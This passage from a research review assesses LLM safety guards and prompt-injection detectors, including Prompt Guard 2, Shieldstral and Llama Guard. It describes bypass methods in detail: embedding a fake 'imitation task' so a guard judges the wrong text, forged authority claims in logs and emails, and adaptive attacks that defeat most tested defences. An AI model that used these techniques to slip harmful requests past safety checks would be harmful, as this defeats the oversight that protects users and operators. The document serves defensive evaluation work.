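Prompt Guard 2 raised the fewest false alarms, but trigger words caused nearly all of them. For example, it might flag a supplier's message asking Maria to override last week's delivery date. Trigger words account for only about 11 percentage points of Lakera Guard's false alarm rate. The paper's headline claim that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50% is based on comparing these prompts with a different set of ordinary prompts, of which Lakera Guard flagged 9.1%. Most of the gap between Lakera Guard's rates on the two sets must come from other differences between the prompts.

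To test whether a question's position affects refusal, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 89.6% when they came second. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%. For Llama 3 with StruQ, they were 6% and 90%, but that result is harder to interpret because the Llama template put the second question in a field for input data, and these methods train a model not to follow instructions found there. The Mistral template put both questions in the same field, so the Mistral results are better evidence of a shortcut based on position.

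The evidence on topics is weaker. Li and colleagues report that average accuracy on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions fell from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign, which they attribute to topics missing from the defence's training data. However, that average and two of the other three for defended models match those from the two-question test, so the effect of topic can't be separated from the effect of position.

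False alarm rates also vary with the choice of harmless text. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 7.4% of the ordinary harmless prompts in this study but 0.4% of those in Fomin's collection. A developer can't assume either rate will hold for a company's email.

### Prompt Guard 2 on agent tasks

Fomin also tested finished guards on indirect injections, which are placed in content such as emails or tool results. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 37.3% of them and Llama Guard 27.4%. Prompt Guard 2's result is far below its recall on Meta's private benchmark, partly because many indirect injections fall outside the model's narrow definition of an attack. The model's low false positive rate also suggests that a lower threshold would catch more. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, presents his own classifier as an alternative. It caught 66.7% of the injections but also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts.

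Detection rates don't show what happens to the agent afterwards. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, measured this while evaluating a rival defence that trains the protected model itself. They placed the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 between the tools and two agents, one built on Gemma and one on Nemotron. They tested the agents on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks and tool results that can include legitimate instructions the agent needs to follow.

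| Benchmark and agent | Attack success without guard | With guard | Tasks completed under attack without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemma | 39.5% | 16.1% | 64.0% | 42.9% |
| AgentDojo, Nemotron | 11.7% | 5.7% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| AgentDyn, Gemma | 53.4% | 37.9% | 55.5% | 34.1% |
| AgentDyn, Nemotron | 17.6% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 15.7% |

The guard cut successful attacks by more than half on AgentDojo and by a little over a quarter on AgentDyn. The agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks, because the software replaced each flagged tool result in full with a notice that it had omitted the data. If Maria's mail tool returns the whole morning's mail as one result, a single flagged paragraph removes her suppliers' emails as well, so the contracts stay safe but the assistant can't answer anyone. A stranger who only wants to disrupt her work could do so by sending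 an injection that the guard is sure to catch.

False alarms caused little of the loss. When there were no attacks, the Gemma agent completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks both with and without the guard, and the guard didn't change its scores on five other tool-use benchmarks either. Removing only the suspicious passage might save more of the work, but the software would need the injection's start and end points, which Prompt Guard 2 doesn't provide.

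On a third benchmark, InjecAgent, the guard's performance closely followed its definition of an attack. In the basic version, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate against Nemotron only from 26.7% to 24.7%. The enhanced version adds an explicit order to disregard earlier instructions. This order raised the success rate without the guard to 33.7%, but the guard reduced it to 0.2%. None of the attacks on the three benchmarks was adaptive.

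### When the judge is wrong

A test of a guard's verdict on a prompt needs only a label for that prompt. To find out whether an attack made the protected model produce something harmful, someone must also assess that model's answer. Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, for this. Some judges, including Llama Guard 3, are themselves guards.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges with human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods on four protected models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 of the answers that a preliminary judge had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only 1,437 of these answers (22%) were rated 3 or higher, which the researchers counted as harmful. The 22% is based on the paper's counts, because its printed percentages for harmful and harmless answers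 are swapped.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For answers from one Llama model, the AUC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from .48 to .64 depending on the attack, where .5 is chance. Agreement between judges didn't guarantee a correct result either, since on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

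These errors tend to inflate attack success rates, especially for methods that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, and an attack makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, even if the protected model never gives a harmful answer. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it ranked as the strongest attack, but it ranked as the weakest after the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision.

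The near-chance results apply only to answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which are unusually difficult cases. The judges would probably do better on a mixture that included plain refusals. People didn't label the answers that the first judge cleared, so the study doesn't measure how many harmful answers that judge missed. Still, Llama Guard 3's poor results are a direct reason for caution about using it as an output guard on answers produced under attack.

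Agent benchmarks can avoid much of this problem. In AgentDojo, ordinary code checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, for example whether the agent sent a particular email. Because no judge has to interpret the wording, these success rates are easier to trust than those for harmful chatbot answers.

### What a fixed set can measure

Fixed sets work well for measuring coverage, such as whether a guard handles a language, a hazard category or a type of injection at all. Prompt Guard 2's results on the two versions of InjecAgent show a gap that a single average would have hidden. Fixed sets also allow a fair comparison between guards, as long as the tester uses the same definition of harm for each and compares recall at the same false positive rate.

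Fixed sets of prompts are best at measuring false alarms, because people who write ordinary emails aren't trying to get flagged. A developer can collect harmless messages from the product itself and count how many the guard flags. The sample has to be large, though. Five false alarms in 500 messages give an estimate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%.

Fixed sets of prompts can't measure how well a guard resists attackers who search for one message it will clear. Testing on whole datasets left out of training doesn't solve this. Fomin warns that a classifier can do well on unfamiliar datasets and still fail against attacks designed to evade it. Measuring that risk requires testing the guard with an adaptive attack.

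## Experiments on guards that judge the wrong text

A guard may clear a harmful email because something in the email swayed its verdict, or because it correctly judged a different passage instead. Both count as the same error on a fixed test set. Researchers can tell them apart with controlled experiments, changing one part of the input at a time and comparing the verdicts.

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, independent researcher Utkarsh Kanwat tested an attack in which the attacker controls only the content that the guard checks. The attacker leaves the harmful request complete and readable, and adds text that imitates the guard's task, including a harmless passage to judge. Kanwat hypothesizes that the guard carries out the imitation task, grades the harmless passage and outputs "safe". The software then forwards the entire text, including the harmful request,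 to the protected model.

### Persuasion or misreading

Kanwat started with Mistral's guard, Shieldstral, and 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Shieldstral scored 75 of them above 0.9. Kanwat then added different kinds of text to these 75 requests and counted how many scored below the threshold of 0.5.

| Text added to the harmful request | Requests cleared, out of 75 |
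|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A plain order to disregard the request | 0 |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0 |
| Part of an imitation task | 0 to 7, depending on the part |
| A complete imitation task with a harmless passage | 75 |
| The same, plus the order to disregard the request | 69 |

The attack worked reliably only when the content contained a complete second task. The plain order got no requests cleared, and adding it to the complete imitation made the attack slightly less successful, which suggests that Shieldstral wasn't obeying instructions in the content. The filler results show that extra length alone doesn't explain the attack's success either.

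The complete imitation lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016. Kanwat also tried a stricter threshold of 0.1, but 84% of the requests still got through.

Kanwat's other main control changed only the passage that the imitation offered for judgement. If the guard is grading this passage, a harmful one should bring back the "unsafe" verdict. Across 39 requests, the attack cleared all of them with a harmless passage and none with a harmful one. A larger run combined 150 requests with 40 passages. The attack cleared 98% of the requests with passages that scored below 0.1 on their own, and none with passages above 0.9.

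The original request still has some influence on Shieldstral's verdict. One borderline passage scored only 0.03 on its own, but when the attack used it, Shieldstral cleared just a third of the 39 requests, and the median score was 0.71. Kanwat also tried to locate the effect inside the network by swapping internal signals between inputs, but this experiment was uninformative. The evidence for misreading therefore comes from how the verdicts change, and for Shieldstral it is strong.

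This explains why some obvious precautions failed. Developers often tell a model to ignore instructions in untrusted content. When Kanwat added such a warning to Shieldstral's policy, the bypass rate didn't change, presumably because the attack doesn't depend on instructions. Simple ways of cleaning up the content or marking its boundaries left the bypass rate between 88% and 93%. Keeping the developer's safety question secret didn't help either, because an attacker who had to guess it could do as well as one who knew it.

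### Results for other guards

Kanwat then built a benchmark of 52 attack families and ran it on five guards. Each family is one way of constructing the imitation, and the benchmark fills it with different harmless passages. The harmful items came from six public datasets. In the table, all figures after the second column are bypass rates in percent.

| Guard | Harmful items flagged without an attack | Best of the 52 families | Imitation chosen before the test | Orders alone | Imitation with a harmful passage |
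|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 99.2 | 71.7 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 100 | 73.6 | 20.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 93.4 | 81.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 100 | 71.7 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

The best family cleared between 93.4% and 100% of the flagged items on every guard, but Kanwat picked it separately for each guard after seeing the results. An attacker who can try many versions would also find the best one. For an attacker with a single attempt, the imitation chosen in advance gives a better estimate of success, and it still cleared at least 71.7% of the flagged items. On Llama Guard 3, 44 of the 52 families cleared more than half of the flagged items, while on Qwen3Guard only eight did.

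Misreading explains some of these results better than others. ShieldGemma cleared about as many items when the inserted passage was harmful (84.3%) as when it was harmless (83.3%), so it can't have been judging that passage alone. Kanwat considers this closer to ordinary evasion, in which unfamiliar text confuses the classifier. Llama Guard 3 did respond to the harm in the passage, but when the added text was harmless and contained no imitation, it still cleared 41.2% of the items it had flagged, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. Part of its weakness is therefore a general sensitivity to added text, and correcting the misreading would not fully fix either model.

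The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is the most discouraging for anyone hoping to solve this through better prompt formatting. Its policy is in a separate system message, which OpenAI trained the model to prioritize over the content. A designer would naturally try this separation first, but the imitation chosen in advance still cleared 71.7% of the flagged items.

Kanwat also tested Llama Guard 4 on 30 AdvBench requests. The guard flagged 29 of them without an attack, but passed all 29 as safe when Kanwat added an imitation suited to its format. With so few requests, the attack's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be as low as 88%. The guard passed none of the 29 when the added text simply asserted that the content was safe, which is evidence against persuasion as the explanation. But Kanwat reached the model through a hosting company's service, and the added text may have disrupted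 the template the company uses to assemble prompts. The test therefore shows that the weakness Meta warns about on its model card can be severe in at least one deployment, but not whether Llama Guard 4 judged the wrong passage.

### Training the guard to score the worst part

The defence starts from the observation that the original guard usually recognises a harmful request when it judges the request alone. Kanwat trained a new version of Shieldstral to give the complete text at least the score that the original gave its most harmful part. For content c, made up of segments s, the training target is

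target(c) = max(f₀(c), max over segments s of f₀(s)),

where f₀ is the score from the original guard, which stays fixed during training.

Suppose a stranger's email contains a harmful request, which the original guard gives 0.97 when it scores the request alone. The stranger adds an imitation task with a harmless passage that scores 0.02. The original guard scores the whole email at 0.04 and clears it. The new guard is trained to give the whole email the largest of these three scores, so its score ends up close to 0.97, far above the threshold.

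The formula includes f₀(c) because some segments are harmful only in combination. If two halves of a message score 0.15 and 0.20 but the whole scores 0.90, the target stays at 0.90. An ordinary email with nothing inserted has no separate segments, so its target is the original guard's score, and training should not change the verdict. Kanwat generated the training attacks and so knew where each segment began and ended. The finished guard doesn't need this information, because it scores the entire text in one pass.

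Kanwat also tried a simpler target, the score of the original message without the attack, and it stopped nearly as many attacks. However, the resulting guard had learned to ignore the inserted passage. When the message was harmless and the inserted passage was harmful, it flagged only 0.8% of the texts. The guard trained on the maximum flagged all of them, and 95.5% to 98.7% when it hadn't been trained on the harmful passages. Anyone who trains a guard against this kind of attack should run the same check, because a low bypass rate alone would have hidden the problem.

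Further training cut the guard's bypass rate from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6% across two runs, measured on attack families and passages that Kanwat kept out of training. Each run took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Kanwat also tried surrounding the content with reserved markers that no content can reproduce. On their own, the markers did not help (the bypass rate was 76.8%), because the guard had not been trained to interpret them.

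The defence had small side effects on Shieldstral. Recall on clean harmful text fell from 47.1% to about 46.5%, and the false positive rate fell from 5.9% to about 5.2%. Kanwat had set limits in advance for how much performance could fall, but the samples were too small to confirm that the true changes lay within them. The side effects were larger on Llama Guard 3. The defence cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the guard flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained an imitation task, up from 2.4%.

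Even a perfect defence of this kind can't make the guard better than it was before the attack. Of 100 harmful requests like those in the test, the original Shieldstral flags about 47 when nobody attacks it, so more than half get through anyway. Under the held-out attacks, it flags roughly 12 and the retrained version flags about 46. *Shieldstral* reports a much better result, an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks. Kanwat applied the same default policy to material from several datasets that define harm differently, which may account for part of the gap.

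### A pattern filter and an attacker with scores

A developer could avoid retraining by writing a filter that flags any content containing text typical of an imitation task. Kanwat built one from a fixed list of patterns. It stopped every attack from the families used in training, but 23.2% of the held-out attacks got past both the filter and the guard behind it, all using wording the list didn't cover. A longer list would catch these attacks, but attackers could still use wording missing from that list.

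The filter also caused many false alarms. Together, the filter and guard flagged 58.6% of harmless structured texts, such as forms, chat logs and FAQs. The original guard flagged 5.8% of the same texts, and the retrained guard 5.0%. Suppliers often send order forms and quoted correspondence, so the filter would be hard to use on Maria's mail. Although the filter is ordinary code with no model, whether it works still depends on the attacker's wording, which isn't true of the approved list of recipients.

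The retrained guard did much worse against an attacker who could see its scores and adjust each attempt in response. Within 300 checks per item, this attacker got 47 of 50 flagged items past the guard. When Kanwat instead tried a catalogue of more than 650 prepared attacks, only four of the 50 got through. The two attackers also drew on different collections of harmless text, so feedback from the scores may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tested the defence only with the catalogue would have badly overestimated it.

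Many of those 47 successes didn't depend on an imitation task, since on 26 of the items the same attacker could also get past the guard by adding ordinary harmless text, chosen with the help of the scores. Training had nearly removed the misreading that Kanwat set out to fix, at least in the forms it covered, but Shieldstral's scores remained sensitive to surrounding text. The reserved markers helped here, though they hadn't elsewhere. The attacker got past a version trained with them on 34 of the 50 items, down from 47, but Kanwat trained only one copy of that version.

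### How far to trust the study

Kanwat is the sole author, and the paper is a preprint. In its favour, Kanwat wrote down the predictions before the main tests and published each one with its outcome, including four that the results contradicted. One of these was that orders alone would clear no more than 10% of items on any guard, but they cleared more than that on ShieldGemma. Kanwat also released the code and result files, so other researchers can check the numbers.

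The passage that Kanwat had selected as harmful turned out to be the borderline one, with a score of 0.03. This spoiled the registered version of the most informative control, so Kanwat later replaced it with the comparison on 39 requests. The larger run with 40 passages was part of a registered plan and mostly supports the same conclusion. Kanwat also added several tests of the defence after seeing a first round of results. One of these, the attacker with access to scores, made the defence look much worse; the late additions would be worrying if they had made it look better.

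Some samples are small, particularly the 30 requests for Llama Guard 4 and the 50 items for the attacker with scores. Differences of a few points between guards or training runs therefore mean little, but the difference between 0 and 75 out of 75 is far too large to be chance. The detailed controls cover only one guard, short texts and English requests.

The study measures only whether the attack gets past the guard. The protected model might still refuse the request, so the bypass rates are an upper limit on how often the attack would cause harm through these guards. Kanwat reported the attack to the makers of all five guards in October 2026, and none had replied when the paper came out.

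### When the guard has only part of the text

In Kanwat's experiments, the guard received the whole text but graded the wrong part. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a guard checking a long text in short windows can miss a harmful request. The protected model recognises the request because it processes the whole text at once.

Prompt Guard 2 has a 512-token window, so a developer may split a long email into chunks, score each one and take the highest score. This covers only part of Kanwat's formula. It omits f₀(c), the score for the complete email, which accounts for harm that appears only when the chunks are combined. A guard with a larger window can supply that score if it stays reliable at that length. Otherwise, the developer can give the protected model no more untrusted text at once than the guard can score in one piece.

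### False claims of authority

A model used as a classifier may be unaffected by plain orders, as Shieldstral is, and still change its verdict when a false claim gives it a reason to. Kanwat tried four false statements that the content had already passed a check, and they cleared between 6% and 19% of 200 items that Shieldstral had flagged, compared with 96% for the imitation task.

The effect was much larger in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), which tested a model that sorts security logs. Attackers write some of the fields in these logs, because a server records the web address a visitor requests or the username they enter, including any message to the model they put there. Pandey and Bhujang gave gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, 120 malicious log entries for each condition. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never led it to label a malicious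 entry benign, but false claims from a supposed authority did so for 68% of the entries.

Three simple defences reduced this figure, but not to zero. It fell to 15% when the prompt marked the fields and described them as untrusted data, and to 22% when a keyword filter also cleaned the fields. With 120 entries, the difference between those two rates may be due to chance. The figure was 33% when the software instead restricted the output to a few permitted answers, since a model restricted in this way can still choose the wrong one.

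Pandey and Bhujang also asked the model to summarise the logs. With no defence, text that imitated the format of trusted output distorted 96% of the summaries. The model left out the attack or played it down but almost never labelled it "benign", so software that looks only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all the failures.

These results come from one model and from synthetic logs, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) provide some independent evidence for the underlying tendency in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They gave three open models medical questions with hints towards a wrong answer, and attributed the hints to people with different levels of expertise. The models followed the hints more often as the apparent expertise rose, although no prompt told them to rank the sources. But answering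 medical questions is a different task from classifying logs, and none of the three models was a guard.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect when they tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities for questions the developer has set, on phishing emails. With claims of authority alone, 3% to 5% of the emails that Jev had flagged got past it. With forged results from an earlier check, up to 24% did, and with a combination of two forgeries, 29% did. GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable general-purpose model, let 33% through under the same combination. Jev's rates are each based on only 62 emails, so they are rough.

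The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Pandey and Bhujang's claims generally named an authority and supplied the verdict, so their experiment can't show which part changed the model's answer. Li, Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately, and in their results a false verdict had more effect than a false title. The task also mattered, since the same kinds of forgery got no harmful requests past Jev when it checked users' messages against a list of specific hazards. The researchers suggest that forgeries are less likely to change Jev's verdict when it has a clear rule to apply than when it must weigh several weak signs, as with phishing.

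A false claim about the input can have the opposite effect on a guard with different training. In the same study, one sentence that misdescribed an email's purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged without that sentence. When the researchers added the same sentence to injected tool results, Prompt Guard 2 flagged more of them, up from 66% to 100%. They attribute this to its training to find injections, which leads it to treat a comment about the input as a warning sign. Developers therefore can't assume that a false claim will fail against one guard because it failed against another.

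Outside comments can sway a model without stating anything false about the case. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions with comments that only reinterpreted known facts. In their proposed defence, the software queries the model again without the outside comments and accepts a changed decision only if the model also reaches it from trusted material alone. The comments then can't alter the final result, and the check needs at most one extra query.

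This works when the case itself comes from a trusted source and the untrusted comments are extra, as they might be on a support ticket. It is harder to apply to Maria's mail, because the guard has to judge the stranger's email and has nothing to assess once the software removes it. Security logs have the same problem, since the field with the false claim may also contain the evidence of the attack. In both cases, the developer can at least store genuine approvals where outsiders can't write, and have the software look for them there.

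## Adaptive attacks and attempts to harden guards

Kanwat's retrained guard stopped nearly all of a large set of prepared attacks but failed against an attacker who could use the guard's scores to adjust each attempt. Researchers have found that many other defences also do worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Some researchers now train guards against attackers that also learn, and others give the guard more information.

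### What an adaptive test must state

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. Cryptographers have made this assumption since the nineteenth century, because secret designs tend to leak and are harder to replace than passwords. The assumption is true for guards with public weights, such as Prompt Guard 2.

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as coming from an injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to attack an agent built on Llama 3.3 and protected by MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the second run, and 95% of the time with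 full knowledge of MELON's design.

Anyone who reports an adaptive test should state how much the attacker knew about the design, and whether they had access to the guard's weights, its scores or only its verdicts. A success rate measured when the attacker could see scores is a poor predictor of how often a stranger would succeed by emailing Maria's assistant, because the stranger never learns whether the guard flagged the message.

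The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt on a guard has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. The same guard can therefore have a correct attack success rate of 2% per attempt and 98% over 200 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances can rise faster than this.

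The tester also has to define success and explain how they checked it, because an automated attack can raise its score by exploiting flaws in how success is measured. While testing the StruQ defence, Nasr and colleagues found that their attack program could do this by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. They checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such errors.

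Besides the bypass rate, the test should include the attack success rate for the whole system, with and without the guard. It should also include the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a guard that flags everything stops every attack.

Even a thorough test can prove only that a guard has a weakness, not that it is secure, because a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed with this budget. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

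### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, ran adaptive attacks on twelve defences. Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, three train the protected model to resist attacks, four use a separate detector, and two (including MELON) rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

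The four detectors were Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor, and two smaller classifiers called Protect AI Detector and PIGuard. The table gives the results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks came from 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and the automated search could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario.

| Guard | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
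|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard would have looked perfect if the researchers had run only the fixed attack. It also did best under the adaptive attack, but the agent completed little more than half as many tasks with PIGuard as without a guard. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

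The agent completed almost as many tasks with Prompt Guard as without it, but Prompt Guard barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. With Llama 3.3 as the protected model, the fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time with or without it. Meta reported much better results on AgentDojo, as did Dhouib and colleagues. The studies used different agents and may have used different thresholds and attack wordings, so the size of Prompt Guard's benefit on this benchmark depends on the set-up.

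Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user's instructions. Detectors could catch more of them only by raising many more false alarms, the problem that led Meta to drop Prompt Guard's "injection" label.

Fixed tests can also give misleading results for the protected model. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no guard in place. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time, with or without Prompt Guard.

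The search program received each detector's verdict and confidence score, so the adaptive rates are best read as a well-prepared attacker's success rates, not as the chance that a stranger's first email gets through.

Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, and they did not measure what resources the attacks required. They left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before processing any untrusted content, because most of the attacks would certainly have failed against such defences. None of the four detectors is a content guard like Llama Guard 4. The results for detectors do agree with earlier work. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered attacks could get past six detectors, in some cases every time.

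### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack AgentDojo agents in 40 challenges. Participants could watch an agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't say whether a defence was in place.

According to the paper, participants beat every challenge, so the 0.0% success rate in its tables for GPT-5 behind Protect AI Detector may be a very small rate rounded down. Participants produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors as a group.

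One challenge used the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the protected model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. For Grok 4, the figures were 1.5% and 8.9%. The scoring is a more likely explanation for these increases than the guard making the agents easier to attack. The shortest successful text won, so contestants who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which would raise the success rate. The percentages can't measure how much the guard helped, but they show that ordinary contestants could get past it.

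At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 attempts. That comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who tests only with an automated attack will probably miss weaknesses that a skilled person would find, but the search is already about as good as one dedicated contestant.

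### Training against an attacker that adapts

Three of the twelve defences worked by training the protected model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks against these three succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the model throughout training did make image classifiers somewhat more robust.

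Researchers call this adversarial training. For a guard G with parameters θ, it tries to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in R(x) of L(G_θ(x′), y) ],

where x is a training text, y is its correct label, R(x) is the set of rewrites that keep its meaning, and L is the loss, which is large when the guard is wrong. The inner part finds the most damaging rewrite of each text, and the outer part adjusts the guard to classify that rewrite correctly. The adjusted guard has different weak points, so the search starts again.

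A sentence can be rewritten in too many ways to check them all, so in practice an attack program searches for rewrites that the guard misclassifies. The guard learns to handle the kinds of rewrites this program finds, but another attacker may try different kinds.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop for a guard that screens users' prompts, starting from Qwen3Guard. In each round, an attack program disguises prompts from the training data and checks whether the guard misclassifies them. It stops at the first disguise that works, or keeps its last attempt if none does. The guard then trains on the disguised prompts with their correct labels, and on the original prompts with equal weight so that it doesn't get worse at classifying plain text. The attack program also uses the results to update its methods before the next round.

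The program disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If it disguised only harmful requests, the guard could learn to flag any elaborate story, the kind of shortcut that Li, Yu and colleagues found in other defences. Because a request for a bread recipe may arrive in the same story as a request for a weapon, the guard has to learn the difference between the requests.

The final guard, DARWIN-Guard, had an average recall of 95.0% on nine safety benchmarks and cleared nearly 100% of the prompts in six harmless datasets. It also did best of the guards tested on two benchmarks of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These results suggest that the adaptive training loop improved recall without the usual increase in false alarms. But the benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts, so they don't measure how often the guard would catch new attacks adapted to it.

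Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, had also used a loop of this kind, training the protected model itself against an attacker that learned. When Qi and colleagues ran their own attack program on the models those projects had released, it succeeded more than 92% of the time against each of them. It also got past YuFeng-XGuard, a recent guard trained on fixed data, nearly every time. LSA and MAGIC had presumably become robust to their own attackers, but that did not protect them from a different one. No one can say whether DARWIN-Guard has escaped this problem until it is tested against someone else's attack program.

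### Judging a sentence in its context

Another way to harden a guard is to give it information that the attacker can't control, such as the user's request. Prompt Guard 2 scores a supplier's email without access to Maria's request. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector that takes the user's request into account.

Their detector scores every sentence of a tool result separately. An existing model, which they leave unchanged, converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If φ is this conversion, q is the user's request, s is the whole tool result and s₋ⱼ is the same text without sentence j, the detector uses two quantities:

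φ(sentence j) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s₋ⱼ).

The first represents the sentence on its own. The second measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the surrounding text. If Maria has asked for replies to suppliers, a line about delivery dates in a supplier's email changes little, while a request to send contracts to an outside address should change much more. A small classifier turns these numbers into a score, and the software deletes the sentences the classifier flags. This keeps the rest of the email, which the software in Dhouib and colleagues' test of Prompt Guard 2 would have discarded.

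Liu and colleagues tested their detector and ten other defences on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. In the adaptive test, a stronger language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt. All figures are percentages, and "tasks" means tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Guard | AgentDojo: tasks | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
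|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 36.7 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Protect AI Detector | 47.4 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| Context-aware detector | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

The new detector let through far fewer attacks than the other three guards and preserved more of the agent's work than PIGuard or Protect AI Detector, but adaptive attacks raised its attack success rate on AgentDojo from 0% to 8%. The AgentDojo results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because a language model generated its training data from examples in the same three groups of tasks used for testing. AgentDyn is the fairer test because it contributed nothing to the training data.

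The adaptive attacker was also weak. With no guard, its attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the fixed attacks. A capable adaptive attacker can always fall back on the fixed attack, so it should never do worse. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Protect AI Detector at least 81% of the time with up to 800 attempts, compared with 16.0% here. The two studies used different protected models, but the gap is large enough that a more persistent attacker would probably beat the context-aware detector well over 8% of the time.

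Liu and colleagues then added adversarial training in two forms. In one, they shifted the detector's numerical inputs slightly in whichever direction made it more likely to miss an attack, without checking whether any real sentence would produce those numbers. In the other, they trained the detector on attacks that a language model had paraphrased in advance. The two forms worked about equally well. The table shows how the results changed as they gave the paraphrased attacks more weight in training.

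| Weight on paraphrased attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | Adaptive attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On AgentDojo, the training eliminated successful adaptive attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter. Liu and colleagues call this loss modest, which seems to understate it. On AgentDyn, the agent could complete almost no tasks with the same setting. A detector trained to flag more instructions will also delete the legitimate ones in AgentDyn's tool results.

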